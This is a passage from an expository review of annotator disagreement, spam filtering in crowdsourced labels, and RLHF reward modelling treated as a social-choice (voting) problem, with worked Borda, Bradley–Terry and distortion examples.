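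Part of the explanation may be that background matters only for certain texts. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analyzed four datasets of harmful language. In two of them, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect alone, but some had effects in combination. In one, hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. In the other, age differences were larger among people with strong political views, and ran in opposite directions for liberals and conservatives. In Kumar's data, the most consistent predictors were whether someone was fine with seeing a particular comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Those answers are so close to the rating itself that they explain little.

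Researchers can also group annotators without using demographics. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped them by how often they agreed. This gave better predictions than majority labels or a separate model for each annotator. But a group formed this way may not include anyone from the group a comment attacks.

The evidence favors Orlikowski's view that demographics are a poor guide to how a particular person will rate a text, especially if that person's earlier ratings are available. Fleisig's argument for consulting the target group doesn't depend on prediction. Her 2024 paper says that people from different backgrounds should be heard even if they often agree, and members of a group have a stake in comments about it however well their ratings can be predicted. The weak link between demographics and ratings is a reason against estimating the group's views by computer, which makes recruiting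 its members more important.

People don't always tell researchers the truth about who they are. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. They found that 52.0% of these workers said questions about age lead them to answer untruthfully, and 41.5% said the same of gender. False answers would make real differences between groups look smaller and make it harder to find members of a target group.

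### Removing spam without removing dissent

Disagreement is worth keeping only if the annotators have read the text. Huang and colleagues dropped 59 of the 207 responses to the Mechanical Turk survey as spam or incomplete.

Many workers thought the usual quality checks were unfair or easy to get around. In the survey, 41.5% said that when a task sets a minimum time, they do something else until it has passed. More than half objected to the "Masters" qualification, which they said Amazon had stopped awarding in 2019, so requiring it shuts out newer workers. Asked what would help with confusing questions, 69.1% wanted to know the purpose of the question. The survey reached only people who were quick to take a task on the site, but it suggests that some apparent carelessness is confusion about what the researcher wants.

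Researchers often look for spammers by checking whose labels are unusual, which could also remove annotators Fleisig wants to keep. She tested this in *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) with two others and Orlikowski, who disagrees with her about demographics. They considered 22 datasets but found only two that met their needs, partly because other researchers had lost or never published the spammers' labels. One was the Mechanical Turk survey, with 40 known spammers among 207 people. The other had 19 known spammers among 123 people who had rated the safety of chatbot conversations.

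They ranked annotators with three common methods, then removed the lowest-ranked annotators a few at a time. MACE estimates how likely each person is to give the true answer, CrowdTruth measures agreement with other annotators while allowing for ambiguous items, and Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. For the chatbot conversations, the methods were most accurate when they removed only the lowest 2–4%. For the survey, no method identified spammers more accurately than assuming there were none. Removing more people tended to reduce the variety of opinion and eventually moved the average label away from that of the genuine annotators.

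The methods fail because they rely on spammers answering at random. Most real spammers gave answers similar to everyone else's, and the rest tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always clicks "not offensive" agrees with the majority most of the time, so they appear reliable. In the invented example, the methods would accept that person but treat the annotator who answered 4 as a possible spammer.

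Fleisig and colleagues conclude that these methods should be used to remove fewer than 5% of annotators. That limits the damage but leaves most of the spam in place. Among the 123 people who rated conversations, it means removing at most six, so at least 13 of the 19 spammers would remain. The researchers also had to rely on other people's judgments of who was a spammer, and two datasets are too few to establish 5% as a general rule.

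Better filters need more information than whether annotators agree. The paper suggests using test questions with indisputable answers and records such as time spent on a task, though some workers easily defeat time checks by waiting out the minimum. The 2024 position paper recommends checking whether annotators give the same answer when they see an item again.

That check could also catch unreliable answers from people who aren't spammers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reanalyzed the PluriHarms ratings by comparing how people scored pairs of prompts. It classified 11.6% of 673 response patterns as inconsistent, in some cases because a person gave very different scores to two equivalent prompts.

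## Human feedback as a voting problem

Perspectivism recommends keeping every annotator's label, but developers still have to combine the labels because a chatbot can give only one answer at a time. In her dissertation, Fleisig points out that this kind of aggregation happens throughout the making of a language model. Many documents shape each response, many users' feedback goes into fine-tuning a single model, and many crowdworkers contribute to the filter for acceptable outputs. She accepts that aggregation makes accurate prediction possible, but she is concerned about what it loses when people disagree and how users can steer models that single companies largely control.

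Majority voting is an open rule, but nobody counts votes in RLHF, so it is harder to see whose preferences win. Progress is also harder to measure when there are no correct answers to check against. The dissertation therefore compares language models to elections, which also combine opinions without a right answer. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) had already examined how far that comparison holds.

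### How RLHF differs from an election

To train the reward model, the part of RLHF that scores outputs, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers output *a* to output *a′* is

$$p(a \succ a') = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(a')}}$$

Here $r(a)$ is the score of *a*. If two outputs have equal scores, people should choose each half the time. If one output scores one point higher, they should choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, they should choose it 95% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until they fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

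Nothing in the formula depends on who is choosing. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, this amounts to assuming that all annotators share the same underlying preferences. An election makes no such assumption, but it has an easier job in other ways, as Dai and Fleisig's comparison shows:

| | Election | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed list of candidates | Unlimited prompts and responses, of which evaluators see a sample |
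| Votes | Often a full ranking from every voter | Scattered comparisons from evaluators who may not represent the public |
| Result | One winner, or a few | A score for every output, including ones nobody has rated |
| Evaluation | Whether the rule meets certain principles, or how much voters benefit | How well the scores carry over to new outputs |

It is as if an election had to rate everyone who might ever run for office.

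Dai and Fleisig cover both cases by describing each output as a list of features and each evaluator as a list of weights. An evaluator's reward for an output is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the evaluator's weight for that feature. The evaluators come from a larger population, and a "voting rule" is any function that turns an output's features into a score for that population's opinion of it.

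### Three ways to judge a voting rule

Dai and Fleisig divide the task into two problems. Generalizing means using people's preferences about some outputs to predict their preferences about others. Aggregating means deciding what score an output should get when people disagree. They argue that RLHF researchers had worked almost entirely on generalizing, which is reasonable only if evaluators don't disagree in meaningful ways.

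They then discuss three ways to judge a rule. The usual way is to measure generalization, for example by testing how accurately the reward model predicts choices between new outputs. Researchers could improve this measure by accounting for evaluators' preference for long or flattering answers. But accuracy is an average, so it can hide errors that affect a minority.

Another way is to set axioms, principles that a rule should satisfy whatever the right answer is. Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers *a* to *b*, *a* gets the higher score. In an ordinary election, Condorcet consistency requires that a candidate who would beat every rival in a head-to-head majority vote wins the election. Dai and Fleisig adapt such axioms to scores, and to outputs and voters that were not in the training data. They drop others, such as the requirement of no ties.

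Distortion measures how much worse off people could be with the chosen option than with the best one when votes show only the order of their preferences, not the strength. For example, someone may like long answers but care much more about avoiding gender stereotypes. A reward model that learned only the preference for long answers would serve that person badly.

The paper reports no experiments and doesn't recommend a particular voting rule. Its value depends on whether the way feedback is aggregated can change the outcome enough to deserve separate study, and a small example suggests that it can.

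### An option can win every vote and still lose

Suppose three evaluators rank three answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin. The Borda count, which gives an answer one point for each answer a voter ranks below it, produces a different winner:

- B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points.
- A gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 points.
- C gets 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 points.

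*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks options in the same order as the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each option any score.

With A's score fixed at 0, fitting the formula to the five rankings gives B a score of about 0.31 and C about −1.24. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, though only 40% do. Because each answer has a single score that must fit all three pairs, B's unanimous win over C raises B's score.

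B may be the right winner, since everyone ranks it first or second, while two people rank A last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable options, which critics say can be bland. Dai and Fleisig suggest that the best rule depends on the decision. They cite the political theorist David Miller's view that the Borda count often works well but that key decisions about values might call for majority rule. They also distinguish preferences that a chatbot can adapt to for each user from judgments that affect everyone.

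B wins only when C is included, which is harder to defend. Without C, A would win 3–2. A chatbot's developers choose which responses to compare, and those responses often include near-copies, which can change the scores of the rest. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but someone still has to decide what counts as similar.

Many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label before training, which changes the winner back to A. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat. A beats two rivals and B beats one. Majority labels, which Fleisig criticizes in hate speech data, therefore give these three evaluators their first choice, whereas keeping all the votes produces the compromise.

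### Counting people or weighing their preferences

Neither rule accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. That slightly improves the chatbot for the majority but could deprive poorer students of their best chance of affording college.

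Dai and Fleisig's version of Condorcet consistency would protect those students if they cared enough. It requires *a* to score higher than *a′* when the average strength of preference for *a* is positive:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_i \sim \mathcal{V}}[\langle \theta_i, a-a' \rangle] > 0$$

Here $\theta_i$ is one evaluator's list of weights and $\mathcal{V}$ is the population. The full definition also allows a minimum margin above zero. Suppose three evaluators mildly prefer *a* (+1 each) and two strongly prefer *a′* (−2 each). The average is (3 − 4)/5 = −0.2, so *a′* must score higher even though most evaluators prefer *a*. In an ordinary election, a Condorcet-consistent rule would choose *a*.

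Dai and Fleisig write that the average "captures the idea of majority preference". That is true only when people on both sides feel about equally strongly. Their definition is a test of average benefit, so calling it Condorcet consistency is misleading.

No rule can always pass this test using ordinary RLHF data. If the two opponents felt only −1 each, the average would be +0.2 and *a* should win, but the votes would still be 3–2. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone, however many there are, can't always reveal which option has the higher average value. They can reveal it when people's opinions vary in the same way for every option, but in the Pell Grant case, a minority cares far more about one option.

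Asking people for more information would help. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can, under some conditions, reveal the mix of preferences in a population. Even then, weighing preferences by strength risks catering to whoever has the most extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

### Honest voters and explicit rules

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) appeared at about the same time as Dai and Fleisig's paper and made a broader case for using voting theory in RLHF. It put more weight on axioms, including ones about how voters behave. In one example, three evaluators would honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, for an average of 5. By answering 0, the first evaluator can pull the average down to 4, closer to their honest rating. Using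 the median would prevent this, since it stays at 6.

Dai and Fleisig consider strategic voting less pressing in RLHF because there are many outputs and no single winner. They cite research on simple classifiers in which about 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to have a substantial effect. Conitzer's group has the stronger case in theory on this point, because the Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences.

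Conitzer and colleagues also question whether every vote should count equally, as it must in an election, when some evaluators have more experience. Fleisig's proposal to consult the group that a comment targets raises the same question.

Their main practical suggestion is to make the voting rule explicit. A jury could rank the responses, and a rule chosen in advance could combine the rankings before the reward model learns from them. Or a model could predict ratings from people's characteristics and combine the predictions for a representative sample of the population. The second approach resembles the system Fleisig built in 2023 and would have the same weakness if those characteristics were mainly demographic.

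### Is one reward model enough?

Recent research supports Dai and Fleisig's claim that aggregation needs attention. The standard view in RLHF is that a single reward model is enough if evaluators mostly agree, and Halpern and colleagues accept that this approach has worked well on tasks where they do. But *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) cites four recent datasets in which people or AI judges split their votes on a substantial share of comparisons. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites a finding by Ali and colleagues from the same year that the choice of annotators and the handling of disagreement can change how a trained model behaves.

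Other results are more favorable to standard practice. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a finding by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majority preferences when a single evaluator labels each comparison. Some split votes may not reflect real differences of opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that annotators sometimes answer without an underlying preference, so no voting rule can recover one in those cases.

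The strongest support for studying aggregation separately comes from work on distortion. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, cite Dai and Fleisig's call for such research and present the first systematic analysis. They assume that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry formula, with a constant *β* for how reliably people choose what they value more. They define distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit people actually get. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about

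$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

When *β* is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The bound is then about 2.5, so in the worst case people get only about 40% of the benefit they could have had. Even unlimited comparisons of the same kind can't fix this.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats in head-to-head votes, rather than scoring outputs. RLHF has a worse guarantee. When developers also keep the model close to its original version, as they usually do, RLHF's worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with *β* or have no limit, depending on how they choose the pairs to compare. These are worst cases in invented populations, not estimates of how badly existing chatbots serve people.

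Nash learning also deals better with cycles, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. No set of scores can represent a cycle. In an experiment with three colors in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a model trained with RLHF always gave the same arbitrary color, while a related voting method produced each color about a third of the time. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such alternatives make the voting rule more explicit, but some of their links to voting theory are not yet settled in practice.

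Research on unanimity complicates Dai and Fleisig's division between generalizing and aggregating. The Borda count never ranks *b* above *a* when everyone prefers *a*. But in 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues showed that a reward model that scores outputs by a weighted sum of features can do so, because fitting other comparisons better may mean getting a unanimous pair wrong. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy found that more flexible models, including some simple neural networks, can fail in the same way.

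In an idealized setting, Hollender and Kraiczy restored unanimity for the weighted-sum model by spreading the comparisons evenly over the ways outputs can differ. Even then, the model could violate majority preferences. Their "voters" are a few principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, since a large group of people would rarely all agree. The result supports Dai and Fleisig's argument that axioms should cover outputs nobody has rated. It also means researchers can't solve voting and generalization as separate problems, because a sound voting rule can fail when a model has to generalize from it.

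### Public rankings of language models

Some public leaderboards ask visitors to compare two models' answers and use a Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. Fleisig's dissertation reports that such rankings are vulnerable to manipulation. Its proposed defenses include a change to the voting rule, called the harmonic Bradley–Terry objective.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* supports the concern, finding that targeted changes to less than 1% of the data can change which model ranks first. Dai and Fleisig's relaxed view of strategic voting therefore doesn't apply to leaderboards, which have far fewer options than RLHF and, unlike RLHF, produce a winner.
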